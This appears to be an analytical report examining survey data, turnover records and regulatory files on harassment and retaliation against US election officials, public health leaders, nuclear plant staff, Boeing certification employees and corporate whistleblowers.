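The Center also asked officials whether they personally knew any election official or worker who had left at least partly because of fear for their safety, increased threats or intimidation. In 2022, 30% said yes, followed by 22% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. The Center's key findings for 2025 and 2026 do not include a figure. These percentages are a poor measure of how many people left, because if one well-known official resigns, dozens of colleagues across the state can truthfully answer yes. Respondents may also be wrong about why the person resigned.

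### How the definition changes the answer

The Brennan Center defined its terms for respondents. Harassment meant persistent, unwanted behaviour that causes distress, fear or discomfort, such as stalking. Abuse included offensive comments or gestures that upset or humiliate someone, so a single bad insult could count. A threat had to communicate an intention to cause harm, openly or by implication. In 2024, 34% of officials reported harassment or abuse, 14% reported threats and 36% reported at least one of the three. These figures imply that about 22% experienced harassment or abuse but no threats, 12% experienced both, and 2% received only threats.

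Another survey from the same year found much higher rates. Issue One's *Turning the Tide on Turnover* cites research by the Elections and Voting Information Center at Reed College, in which nearly 70% of election officials had experienced intimidation, about 60% harassment and about 30% threats. The rate for threats is twice the Brennan Center's. Differences in wording or in who answered could explain the gap, and it is unclear which estimate is more accurate. Comparing years within one survey series is safer than combining figures from different surveys.

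Survey results for health departments also depend on definitions. The CDC asked workers whether they had felt bullied, threatened or harassed, and left them to decide what those words meant. Horney and colleagues asked about threats to the respondent or anyone else in the agency, so ten coworkers could report the same threat.

### Who did not answer

About nine in ten of the election officials the Brennan Center invited to take its 2026 survey did not take part. The Center weighted the answers by region and jurisdiction size, so that small Midwestern towns, for example, counted in proportion to their number. Neither the weighting nor the published margin of error accounts for the possibility that officials with threats to report were more willing to answer than others in similar jurisdictions.

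The Delaware study gives some idea of how large the effect can be, because Horney and colleagues had first-survey answers from the people who later dropped out. In 2020, 99 of the 390 respondents (25%) said that they or someone in their agency had received personal threats. Of those 99, 35 (35%) took the second survey, compared with 50 of the other 291 (17%). Because people who had reported threats were about twice as likely to come back, they made up 41% of those who returned and 21% of those who did not. *Threats to public health workers*, an article on the university's news site, UDaily, wrongly reported this as a rise over time, from 25% to 41% in the follow-up survey.

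If election officials who had been threatened, harassed or abused were also twice as likely as others to answer in 2026, the true share would be about 19% instead of 32%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because they were overworked or afraid, it would be about 48%. The Delaware study supports the first possibility, but it was small and recruited people through professional networks and social media.

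The uncertainty is just as wide for health departments, because only 24% answered Ward and colleagues' survey. The share of all departments that had experienced harassment could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the rest had, to 90%, if all of them had, though neither extreme is likely. Western departments were the least likely to answer, and they made up about 13% of all departments but 40% of the local cases in Ward and colleagues' search of news reports. This suggests that the survey missed some badly affected places. However, the news reports concerned officials who had left or might leave, so they don't measure harassment directly.

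Professional associations emailed the CDC survey link to about 24,000 members and asked supervisors to pass it on to their staff. Nobody knows how many people received it, so a response rate can't be calculated. The number of responses was large, given that the country had nearly 250,000 state and local public health workers in 2014, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative.

### Officials who had already left

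These surveys rarely include people who quit because of threats, whose answers would matter most. The more people the threats drive out, the more the surveys understate the problem. Suppose that 40 of 100 officials receive threats, and that 20 of those 40 quit, along with 5 of the other 60. A survey of the 75 who remain would find that 20 of them, or 27%, had received threats, compared with 40% of the original group.

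The CDC opened its survey to anyone who had worked at a health department in 2020, including those who had since left. But people who no longer had a supervisor or a membership in a professional association were less likely to receive the link. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* interviewed officials about why they had left. Several had feared for their own safety and their families', and most felt that supervisors and colleagues, such as county commissioners, were against them. Such interviews can explain a departure in detail, but without similar interviews of people who stayed, they can't show which of these experiences led officials to leave.

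### Fear without departure

Many officials stay in their jobs despite being afraid. In 2022, 54% of election officials worried about their colleagues' safety, yet they rated their job satisfaction at 8 out of 10 on average. More officials worry about their colleagues than about themselves. In 2026, 52% were concerned about their colleagues' safety, and 23% were concerned about being assaulted at home or at work.

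*Public health officials detail threats, changed landscape post-pandemic*, a CIDRAP News article, includes interviews with two health officials who reacted differently to similar treatment. Kris Ehresmann, a public face of Minnesota's pandemic response, received daily hate mail and threats to her safety. She retired early in 2022, which she had already been considering, and said she did not want to die early from stress. People came to the house of Jeff Duchin, the health officer for Seattle and King County, to threaten him. He was still in his post when the article appeared, and said the sheriff's office had supported him well. A survey taken before Ehresmann left could have recorded similar fear in both of them.

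The same article claims that a third of public health leaders left because of threats. This seems to misstate Ward and colleagues' finding that 36% of the officials who left had reported harassment. That figure is a share of departures, not of all leaders, and does not establish why the officials left.

Officials who stay may still discourage others from joining. More than half of the election officials in the 2026 Brennan Center survey worried that threats, harassment and intimidation would make it harder to keep or recruit election workers. In the Reed College survey, only 22% of respondents said they would encourage their children to work in election administration, down from 41% in 2020.

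## Records of who left public health and election offices

Surveys miss most of the people who have already left. Researchers and journalists have counted departures either by collecting public reports of them or by comparing official lists of who held each post at different dates. The lists give a more complete count, but neither source reliably records why someone left.

### Departures of public health leaders

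In late 2020 the Associated Press and KHN (Kaiser Health News) counted at least 181 state and local public health leaders in 38 states who had resigned, retired or lost their jobs since the pandemic began. They called it the largest exodus of public health leaders in American history. The reasons varied widely. Oxiris Barbot left as New York City's health commissioner after clashing with the mayor over control of the virus response. Karen Koenemann, public health director of Pitkin County, Colorado, resigned burnt out after eight months of twelve-hour days, and said she got only criticism for her work. Linda Vail, the health officer of Ingham County, Michigan, received death threats but said she was able to stay because elected officials and the community supported her.

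Ward and colleagues started from a later version of this list, with 190 departures, and added others from the local health officials' association and their own searches, for a total of 222 between March 2020 and January 2021. They then searched news reports, social media accounts and the minutes of local health boards for signs that these officials had been harassed, as well as 34 others who had reportedly been at risk of leaving but were still in their posts.

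| Outcome | Officials | With reports of harassment |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 120 | 53 (44%) |
| Retired | 58 | 13 (22%) |
| Fired | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Left in another way | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| All departures | 222 | 80 (36%) |
| Stayed | 34 | 32 (94%) |

Officials who stay seldom make the news unless something has happened to them, so among those who stayed, the search mostly found people who had faced harassment. The last row therefore does not mean that harassment keeps people in their jobs.

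The country has roughly 2,500 state and local health departments, so the 222 departures in the table amount to about 9% of leaders, and the 80 with reports of harassment to about 3%. Both figures are far below the common claim that a third of health leaders left because of threats. Most of the reported harassment did not involve threats. Ward and colleagues found only 10 departures, 7 of them resignations, among officials who had reportedly received threats to their own or their family's safety. Another 20 officials with such threats stayed, as did six of the seven whose personal details had been published.

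In the survey of 583 health departments, Ward and colleagues asked whether anyone had resigned, moved to another post or lost their job because of political pressure or conflict with political leaders over COVID-19. Twenty-five departments reported that this had happened to at least one leader, 32 leaders in all. If those surveyed were typical, the national total would be about 130, compared with 174 local departures of every kind in the public reports. Either political conflict caused a large share of the departures, or departments that had experienced it were more likely to respond.

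### Why the 36% and the 57% cannot be compared

Harassment affected 57% of the departments in the survey but appears in the reports on only 36% of the officials who left. The survey asked about harassment directly and included departments where the only target was a junior employee or the department itself, whereas the 36% includes only cases that someone mentioned in public. The gap between the figures therefore does not show that harassment made leaders less likely to leave.

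A closer comparison is with the 43% of departments that reported harassment of their leaders. Suppose 43% of all leaders faced harassment. If the public reports included every case among those who left, harassed leaders left at about three-quarters of the rate of the others. If the reports omitted two in five cases, 60% of those who left had been harassed, and harassed leaders left at about twice the rate of the others. Nobody knows how many cases the reports omitted, so the data fit either conclusion. The reports could also overstate the share of departing leaders who were harassed, because journalists may be more likely to cover a departure that involves harassment.

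A proper test would compare how departure rates changed from their pre-2020 levels for officials who had and had not faced harassment, using the same source and period for both groups. For example, if 10% of each group left each year before 2020, and the rates then rose to 16% for harassed officials and 12% for the rest, harassment might account for 4 of the 6 extra percentage points in the first group. Even that would not be conclusive, because the officials who faced the most harassment may also have worked the longest hours or had the most hostile county commissioners.

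No such baseline exists for the Associated Press list, but average tenure gives a rough one. *New local health officials* reports that the average tenure of public health executives has fallen from around nine years in the early 2000s to around seven. If leaders stay for seven years on average, one in seven leaves each year, or about 300 in ten months across 2,500 departments, which is more than the 222 that Ward and colleagues found. Their list therefore probably missed many quiet departures, and it can't establish that the exodus was the largest in history, although *New local health officials* reports that turnover jumped during the pandemic.

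State figures have the same weakness. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* counted 51 local health officials who left their posts between March 2020 and August 2021, in 41 of the state's 105 counties. Without a count for an earlier period of the same length, there is no way to tell how many of them would have left anyway.

### Intending to leave and leaving

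Much of the research on harassment measures whether people want to leave, because researchers can ask that directly in a survey. NACCHO, the association of local health officials, published a study of how harassment relates to intending to leave. Ward and colleagues cite James Caillier's research on federal employees, which found that those who also experienced intimidation were 1.8 times as likely to intend to resign. How much this matters depends on how many of them do resign.

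The Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey (PH WINS) records government health staff's plans every few years. In 2021 about 27% were considering leaving within a year, according to *Public health workforce survey data (2016–2021) related to employee turnover*. Of the 31% who were considering leaving at all, roughly a third planned to take a public health job with another employer.

JP Leider of the University of Minnesota and colleagues measured actual departures by comparing the staff of agencies that took part in both 2017 and 2021. According to the de Beaumont Foundation, which helped produce the study, 46% of employees had left by 2021, including 77% of those with less than five years' experience. The study covers all staff, not only leaders. McDill (2023), in *Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left their jobs*, gives the number of employees as 150,352.

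A loss of 46% over four years is about 14% a year if people left at a steady rate, roughly half the 27% who were considering leaving within a year in 2021. The two figures cover different periods, and considering leaving is a weak form of intention, but the gap is a reason not to treat intentions as a forecast of departures.

More than two of the four years covered by the 46% figure came before the pandemic, so it does not measure the pandemic's effect either. Agencies also replaced many of the people who left, so the workforce did not shrink by that much, despite the headline of Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *U.S. governmental public health workforce shrank by half in five years* (2023). *Aggregated 50-State, Regional, and State-Level Trends in State and Local Government Health Employees* found that the number of state and local health employees per million people was stable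 over 2000 to 2023 as a whole, and that employment rose in many states from 2020.

Election officials, by contrast, seem to have left at a higher rate than they expected to. About 20% of those surveyed in 2022 expected to quit before the 2024 presidential election. At the turnover rate researchers later measured, nearly 30% would have left in that time. Some may have changed their minds, and others lost an election, reached a term limit or died, which a survey of intentions would not capture.

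### Turnover in election offices since 2000

The record for elections is much better. Ferrer, Thompson and Orey (2024), in *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000–2024*, assembled the names of 18,644 chief local election officials in 6,290 jurisdictions across all 50 states. They used state directories, election results and other public records to identify the chief at each even-year general election. They count an office as having turned over if its chief was not the same person as four years earlier.

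| Period | Offices with a new chief |
|---|---|
| 2000–2004 | 28% |
| 2004–2008 | 31% |
| 2016–2020 | 34% |
| 2018–2022 | 39% |
| 2020–2024 | 41% |

The last figure comes from a 2025 update, and States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025) gives it as 40.9%. The last two periods overlap, so a person who left in 2021 counts in both. Turnover has risen 13 percentage points since 2004, and 6 of those points came by 2020, before the wave of threats that followed that year's presidential election.

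To estimate how many of the later departures were unusual, Ferrer and colleagues fitted a straight line to turnover rates from 2004 to 2020 and extended it to 2022. The line predicted about 35%, and the actual rate was 39%. The 4-point excess is equivalent to about 250 of 6,290 offices. Measured against the 2004–2020 average of 31%, the excess would be 8 points. The line is the better baseline because turnover was already rising, but it assumes that the rise would have continued. Turnover also varies for no obvious reason, and in 2016 it was 2.6 points above the trend from earlier years. Extending the same line to 2024 gives roughly 36%, about 5 points below the actual 41%.

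These excess departures reflect everything that changed after 2020, including the pandemic and new election laws as well as threats. But even if the national excess is small, threats could have had a large effect on the officials who received them. In a 2022 survey by Reed College, about 25% of officials said they had experienced abuse, harassment or threats in the previous two years. If those officials accounted for the whole 4-point excess, their turnover would have been 16 points higher than expected, or 51% instead of 35%.

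The national turnover rate also gives a Wisconsin village the same weight as Los Angeles County. Wisconsin alone supplies 1,779 of the 6,290 jurisdictions, and 93% of all jurisdictions have fewer than 100,000 residents of voting age. In these smaller places, turnover rose gradually from 27% in 2004 to 40% in 2024. In the larger ones, it averaged around 35% with no clear rise between 2004 and 2020, then jumped to 46% in 2022 and was still nearly 46% in 2024. Most Americans live in the larger jurisdictions, so the jump affected far more voters than the national rate suggests.

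When the first results came out, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *New Data Provides Insights into Twenty Years of Election Official Turnover* described "only a slight uptick" in turnover after 2020. Rachel Orey, one of the researchers, was more worried after the 2024 figures, and said in Parks (2025), *Voting officials are leaving their jobs at the highest rate in decades*, that the rise was in line with the burnout, threats and harassment officials faced.

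### Half the counties in the West

Issue One, a group that campaigns for better protection of election officials, studied 11 Western states in more detail. Between the elections of November 2020 and November 2025, the chief election official changed at least once in 211 of 414 counties, or about half. At a steady rate, that is about 43% over four years, close to the national figure of 41%.

Issue One's earlier study, *The High Cost of High Turnover* (2023), drew attention to Nevada and Arizona, the region's two battleground states. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 59% of county voting officials in Nevada and 55% in Arizona were new since 2020, but it was unclear how this compared with previous cycles. NOTUS's *Harassment Is Driving Local Election Officials in Swing States Out of Their Jobs* later reported that turnover among clerks in both states and in Michigan was twice as high in 2020–2024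 as in 2016–2020.

By November 2025, every county in Arizona had lost at least one chief election official. This is partly because most Arizona counties have two such posts, and Issue One counted a county if either changed hands. If each official had a 41% chance of leaving, independently of the other, 65% of counties with two posts would lose at least one. In New Mexico, 91% of counties had turnover, but 76% of the officials who left had reached a term limit.

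Issue One also classified the reasons for leaving. Across the region, about 76% of departures were voluntary, 13% were due to term limits and 5% to lost elections. The rest were deaths, dismissals and changes in which office ran elections. The voluntary group includes Dena Dawson, who left Lane County to become Oregon's elections director, and Nichol Scribner, who resigned in Sanders County, Montana, citing multiple threats and continuing health problems. Joe Gloria, who ran elections in Las Vegas, took a job with an association of election professionals after threats that also reached his son. At the height of the harassment, police came to the house every hour. Even a detailed personnel file might give only one reason for a departure like his.

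Some officials seem to have left more because of local politicians than because of anonymous callers. Lisa Marra resigned as elections director in Cochise County, Arizona, after the board of supervisors illegally asked her to release ballots for a full hand count. She called her working environment "physically and emotionally threatening". In Lincoln County, Montana, the election administrator and two colleagues resigned on the same day in March 2023. One of them blamed tension with county commissioners who repeated national claims about election fraud.

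Issue One's state figures add up to 152 officials with fixed terms who left voluntarily, of whom 93 (61%) left before their terms ended. This suggests many had not simply decided against another term, but there is no figure for how common early departures were before 2020.

### Age, workload and funding

The share of election officials aged 50 or over rose from about 63% in surveys between 2004 and 2008 to 74% in 2020. By early 2024, 62% of those aged 65 or over in 2020 had left, compared with 36% of those between 50 and 65. Ferrer and colleagues did not have enough data to calculate how much ageing added to turnover. If officials over 50 leave at a rate 20 points higher than younger ones, the shift since the 2000s would add about 2 points to the turnover rate, a modest part of the total rise. Ageing is also gradual, so it does not explain a sudden jump in large jurisdictions well. But age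 and threats can act together, since an official who is already eligible to retire gives up little by leaving a few years early.

In *The Effect of Workload on Public Official Retention*, Ferrer tested whether officials who run more elections are more likely to leave. The average jurisdiction holds between 2.2 and 2.5 elections a year. Comparing the same jurisdictions over time from 2014 to 2020, Ferrer found no statistically significant link between the number of elections and turnover. If anything, turnover was slightly lower when there were more elections. This is evidence against one version of the workload explanation, but it doesn't cover the years after 2020 or work that doesn't depend on the number of election days, such as cybersecurity, records requests and learning new laws. In 2020 a third of jurisdictions had no full-time election staff, so even a small increase in such work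 could be hard to absorb.

Orey also pointed to chronic underfunding, and Parks cites a Brennan Center survey in which one in five officials reported having a budget request denied. Low funding may well explain why turnover is high, but it could explain the jump after 2020 only if funding suddenly got worse in large jurisdictions, and none of these studies tested that.

### Whether turnover was higher where threats were more common

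Differences between jurisdictions fit the idea that hostility drove some officials out. In the 2022 Reed College survey, 67% of officials in jurisdictions with more than 250,000 residents reported harassment, compared with 20% in those with fewer than 25,000, and turnover rose most in large jurisdictions. Issue One found that the chief official had changed in 80% of Western counties where the 2020 presidential result was within 5 points, compared with 40% where the margin was over 50 points.

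Close counties may differ from one-sided ones in other ways, including size. To allow for size, Ferrer and colleagues matched places by population when they compared those that Joe Biden won in 2020 with those that Donald Trump won. The recent rise in turnover was still steeper in the places Biden won. The difference between battleground states and other states was smaller. Turnover rose from 33% in 2018 to 40% in 2022 in battleground states, and from 32% to 37% elsewhere. The 2-point difference between these increases could be due to chance.

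In the most direct test, Ferrer and colleagues linked their turnover records to a 2023 Reed College survey that asked officials whether they had experienced threats or harassment, or knew someone who had retired because of them. Turnover was similar in places with more and less reported harassment. The researchers treat this as evidence that harassment is not a leading cause of turnover, but they don't consider it conclusive because the survey was not designed for this purpose.

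One reason to doubt this null result is that the survey reached whoever held the post in 2023. If threats drove out a county's official in 2021, the successor could truthfully report no harassment, and the county would appear to have high turnover and no threats. A better study would record threats first and then follow the same officials to see who left. *Voluntary Separations and Workforce Planning*, by Leider, Sellers and colleagues, did this for intentions to leave, following 15,128 public health staff from 2014 to 2017.

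### Who took over

A departure does less damage if the successor knows the work. In the Reed College survey, officials who became chief after 2022 had more than eight years of experience in elections on average, and those in large jurisdictions had spent 11 years in the field before taking the post. Many had been deputies. Parks reports that nearly 60% of replacements had worked in elections before and almost 80% had worked in government. Chiefs rarely took a similar post elsewhere in the same state; Ferrer and colleagues found only 127 cases since 2000.

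Still, the share of chiefs with at least six years in the top job fell from 60% in 2006 to 47% in 2024. Promoting a deputy also opens a vacancy in the deputy's post, which these records do not track.

In a preliminary analysis, Ferrer and colleagues found no discernible fall in voter participation where the chief election official had changed. But turnout is a narrow measure. It would not show whether a new official was quicker to give in to pressure, or much about whom local politicians choose when an experienced official leaves. Cathy Darling Allen, the Shasta County clerk who had found a surveillance camera at her poll workers' entrance, retired in May 2024 with heart failure, writing that she needed to reduce her stress. Her successor resigned within a year, also for health reasons. The county's supervisors then appointed Clint Curtis, who according to Issue One has embraced fringe theories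 associated with the election denial movement.

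## Complaint files and inquiries in nuclear power, aviation and finance

Complaint files and official inquiries can sometimes show why someone left a job, which most departure records do not. Investigators question witnesses, read internal documents and judge whether an employer punished someone for raising a concern. In the files from nuclear power, aviation and finance, most of the pressure came from employers, so the people who faced it are more like safety staff at an AI company than a county health officer is.

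### Retaliation at Millstone

Northeast Utilities owned Millstone, a nuclear power station in Waterford, Connecticut, that had three reactors in the 1990s. From the late 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received many complaints about safety at the plant and about managers who harassed employees for raising concerns.

In one early case, an engineer concluded that a safety system at Unit 1 was inoperable. NRC investigators found that managers had harassed him to influence the evaluation, then retaliated by passing him over for a vacancy. By the investigators' account, the managers wanted a different technical conclusion, not just silence. Northeast Utilities denied breaking the rule that protects employees. The engineer's work still became a basis for declaring the system inoperable.

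The company's leaders had known about the wider problem for years. In August 1991, an internal task group described a lack of respect and trust between employees and managers. An outside contractor found in May 1995 that some of the old culture remained, and a company study in January 1996 found that managers tended to punish people who raised safety concerns instead of rewarding them. A team from the NRC then reviewed ten years of complaints and reported that management had already heard about every problem the team found (NRC, 1996).

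The team counted an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone. The vast majority had little safety significance, though many involved potentially important faults in procedures or quality assurance, and a few turned out to matter for safety. A manager can more easily excuse retaliation in these conditions, because almost any single complaint can be described as trivial. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, notes that the plant's owner, a contractor and NRC inspectors separately traced the build-up of safety problems to workers' fear of retaliation.

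The team also criticised the NRC. Some of its staff had treated allegations as a burdensome distraction from more important work. They had under-reacted to claims of discrimination and had not appreciated the potential for a chilling effect. According to *Millstone ghosts emerge with new problems*, an article in the local newspaper The Day, the NRC cracked down hard only after pressure from the media and politicians.

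### The order for independent oversight

Unit 1 shut down for refuelling in November 1995, and the company shut down the other two reactors in February and March 1996 after finding defects in safety equipment. In June the NRC put all three in a category of plants that needed the Commission's permission to restart.

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (24 October 1996) set two conditions for restarting any of them. Within 60 days the company had to produce a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. It also had to hire an outside organisation to oversee the plan, staffed by people who had not been involved in the work they would be checking. The overseers had free access to the site, surveyed employees and audited investigations of harassment. They reported to the NRC and the company at the same time, so the company could not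 edit their findings first. If an employee refused to take a safety concern to either the company or the NRC, the overseers had to pass it to the NRC themselves and limit who learned the employee's name. The order lasted until the company could show by its performance that the problem was gone.

Earlier citations had not changed the company's behaviour. This order put far more pressure on it because the reactors earned nothing while idle. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million, then a record, for the plant's safety problems. But the Union of Concerned Scientists attributes the company's near-bankruptcy to the cost of repairs and the lost revenue.

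The company hired Little Harbor Consultants as overseer, with the NRC's approval. Because the company was paying, the contract barred Little Harbor from doing any other work for it until 12 months after the order ended. This removed one incentive to report favorably on the company. NRC staff reported the results to the Commission in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) and *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999).

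| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff handling employees' concerns | 3–4 before the order | About 25 in April 1998 |
| Employees' average rating of their leaders, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 in November 1996 | 5.80 in November 1997 |
| Parts of the organisation with a recognised problem | 33 in mid-1997 | 9 in March 1998 |
| Allegations sent to the NRC | 42 a year on average | "Substantial decrease" in late 1998 |

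None of these figures measures retaliation directly. The number of staff reflects effort rather than results. The fall from 33 problem areas to 9 is hard to interpret because the company had stopped listing problems it caught early. Callan warned that the count might no longer be a useful indicator. The ratings had reached 5.70 by June 1997, a month before the NRC approved Little Harbor's oversight plan. Most of the improvement therefore came before the outside oversight was fully under way, though after the company had begun carrying out its own plan. There is no rating from before the order to compare with.

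Fewer allegations to the NRC could mean that employees trusted the company more or that they were more afraid, but other evidence favours trust. The company's own concerns programme received about 14 cases a month in 1997, four times the rate at which the NRC used to receive allegations, although the programme also covered matters such as sexual harassment. According to Travers, an "overwhelming majority" of employees said in surveys and interviews that they were willing to raise concerns, and a strong majority of those who had used the programme would use it again.

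Retaliation continued after the new programme started. In the summer of 1997 the company disciplined people connected with its training department, leading to new allegations of discrimination. It also took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves, then decided the action was inappropriate and reversed it. Afterwards it set up an Executive Review Board, which examined every reprimand, suspension, demotion or dismissal before it took effect. The board asked whether the punishment might be retaliation or have a chilling effect.

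This board was the part of the remedy that most directly affected whether people kept their jobs, because it could stop a dismissal instead of compensating for one. The measures in the table are not enough to judge how well it worked, because they don't cover how many punishments it blocked or whether employees who had raised concerns stayed as long as their colleagues.

Unit 3 restarted in July 1998 and Unit 2 restarted later, while Unit 1 closed for good. In January 1999 Travers recommended ending the order but noted "some fragility" in the new programmes. Diaz (1999), in *Commissioner Diaz' Comments on SECY-99-010*, agreed that the company had met the order's conditions.

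The NRC took longer to decide what had happened to individual employees. In 1999 it concluded that the company had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995, but it did not find enough evidence in the case of three others who lost their jobs in 1996 (NRC, 1999). The NRC's *Independent Review of Millstone Firings Ordered* (1999) explains that the agency's inspector general had questioned its handling of the 1996 dismissals because NRC staff first concluded that discrimination had probably occurred and then changed their minds. Even investigators with legal powers and access to the site could disagree about a dismissal more than two years later.

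The NRC calls its goal a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees are not afraid to raise concerns with their managers or the NRC, and someone reviews those concerns promptly and tells them the result. Its policy statement on this was issued in May 1996, five months before the Millstone order, and resulted from a review that began in 1993. NRC regulations already prohibited retaliation, but the policy added an expectation that companies would create this environment before anyone had to complain. After Millstone, NRC staff (1997) proposed using the number of allegations as one sign of the work environment at other plants, and looked more closely at four of them, including San Onofre in California.

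### Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers to do some of its work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. At Boeing, employees known as unit members carry out inspections and sign approvals on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them and decides on their promotions. A safety tester at an AI company is in a similar position, except that the unit member's signature has legal force.

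In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the US House of Representatives' inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, cited the figures in a letter to colleagues. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of September 2020 discusses the survey in its chapter on production pressure. The survey measured what employees perceived and feared, so it does not show how many approved something they should have rejected, or that this pressure caused the crashes.

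The FAA was also investigating, and wrote to Boeing in June 2019 and March 2020 about possible undue pressure on unit members, according to Claims Journal (2020). In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million, alleging that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with their work. Most of the proposed amount was for setting up the programme improperly.

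Congress banned such interference in December 2020, in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. A supervisor at a maker of large aircraft may not harass, berate or threaten unit members to influence their work for the FAA, or give them duties that conflict with that work. The Act also ordered an expert review of Boeing and other manufacturers in the programme.

The review panel had 24 members from the FAA, NASA, Boeing, unions, universities and elsewhere, according to Aerospace Testing International. It drew on more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Employees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Koenig (2024) described this as a "disconnect" between senior management and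 the workforce.

Boeing had by then changed who managed the unit members. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) summarises the panel's view that this reduced but did not eliminate opportunities for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed first. A supervisor who can no longer order a unit member to sign may still influence that member's pay the next year. A ban on threats does little to prevent this, because a supervisor can give a poor ranking without threatening anyone, and the ranking usually has several possible explanations.

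The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) records that the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. But direct pressure had continued after the ban. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could keep to its delivery schedule. The fines also covered hundreds of other violations and came to a small fraction of the price of one such aircraft. At Millstone, by contrast, the company could not sell any power until it satisfied the regulator.

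The Boeing record cannot show whether the ban made pressure less common, because the 2016 survey and the 2024 review used different questions and covered different people. Neither establishes how many unit members left or lost their posts.

### Employees who exposed corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed a little under a fifth of them, and journalists and industry regulators also exposed many. Investors, auditors and the financial regulator did not expose most of the frauds.

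Those employees often said they were punished for it. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reports that in 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed as a result.

The 82% is based on what the employees alleged in fewer than 40 cases, so each case moves the figure by more than 2 percentage points. It is not the risk that an average employee would face, because the study covers only public frauds and so leaves out employees who told a manager and saw the problem fixed quietly. It also leaves out anyone who stayed anonymous, and anonymity gives some protection. Some of the named employees may have gone public only because the company had already dismissed them, in which case the study would overstate how often speaking out leads to dismissal.

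In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of public companies who report fraud. According to CFO magazine, the share of detected frauds that employees brought to light then fell from 21% to 16%. Luigi Zingales attributed the drop mainly to the lack of incentive to come forward. But the law also tightened auditing, and if auditors caught more frauds, the employees' share would fall even if just as many employees spoke up. The number of cases was also small enough that the drop could be chance.

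### How retaliation complaints end

An employee who suffers retaliation prohibited by Sarbanes-Oxley can complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the US Department of Labor. OSHA handles complaints under 25 laws in all, including laws for aviation, nuclear power and many other industries. *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*, by Conn Maciel Carey, a law firm that advises employers, explains the process. Investigators check that the complaint meets the legal requirements, ask the employer for its account and let the employee reply. They may then interview witnesses, examine documents and try mediation before deciding whether there is reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred.

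The latest results that OSHA has published by law run to September 2023. The table adds up the six fiscal years from 2018.

| Outcome, 2018–2023 | Finance (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Aviation | Nuclear power | All laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 9 (1%) | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) | 203 (1%) |
| Settled | 156 (19%) | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) | 4,570 (24%) |
| Dismissed | 466 (58%) | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) | 10,808 (57%) |
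| Employee went to court instead | 89 (11%) | 0 | 6 (4%) | 325 (2%) |
| Withdrawn | 83 (10%) | 60 (12%) | 17 (11%) | 3,097 (16%) |
| Total | 803 | 484 | 159 | 19,003 |

OSHA almost never upholds a retaliation complaint, and employees who get anything usually get it through a settlement. OSHA counts both settlements and upheld complaints as positive outcomes, which gives a success rate of about 25% across all the whistleblower laws it enforces and 21% for Sarbanes-Oxley. In fiscal 2023 alone, it upheld 23 of 3,649 complaints, or 0.6%.

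Sarbanes-Oxley lets employees take their case to federal court if they have no final decision after 180 days. About one in nine did so, nearly ten times as many as won a finding from OSHA. Going to court is expensive, so these employees may well have had stronger cases than average. The table does not show how they fared.

The percentages cover only complaints that OSHA formally opened, or "docketed". In fiscal 2025 OSHA received 14,125 complaints and docketed 3,352 (24%), according to its 2027 budget request. Many of the rest fell outside its authority. It completed 3,245 investigations that year.

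OSHA's open investigations were 151 days old on average in fiscal 2025, down from 187 the year before, according to its budget request. The request does not give the average time to a decision. If complaints arrived at a steady rate and each took equally long, that time would be about 300 days, because open cases would on average be halfway through. If some took much longer than others, the average time would be shorter than that. The average age fell partly because two special teams worked through the oldest cases. The number of staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025.

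The Labor Department has proposed moving responsibility for the 24 laws that do not concern workplace safety, including Sarbanes-Oxley, to a new Office of Civil Rights for 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* notes that some complaints fall under more than one law, so two offices might have to handle the same case.

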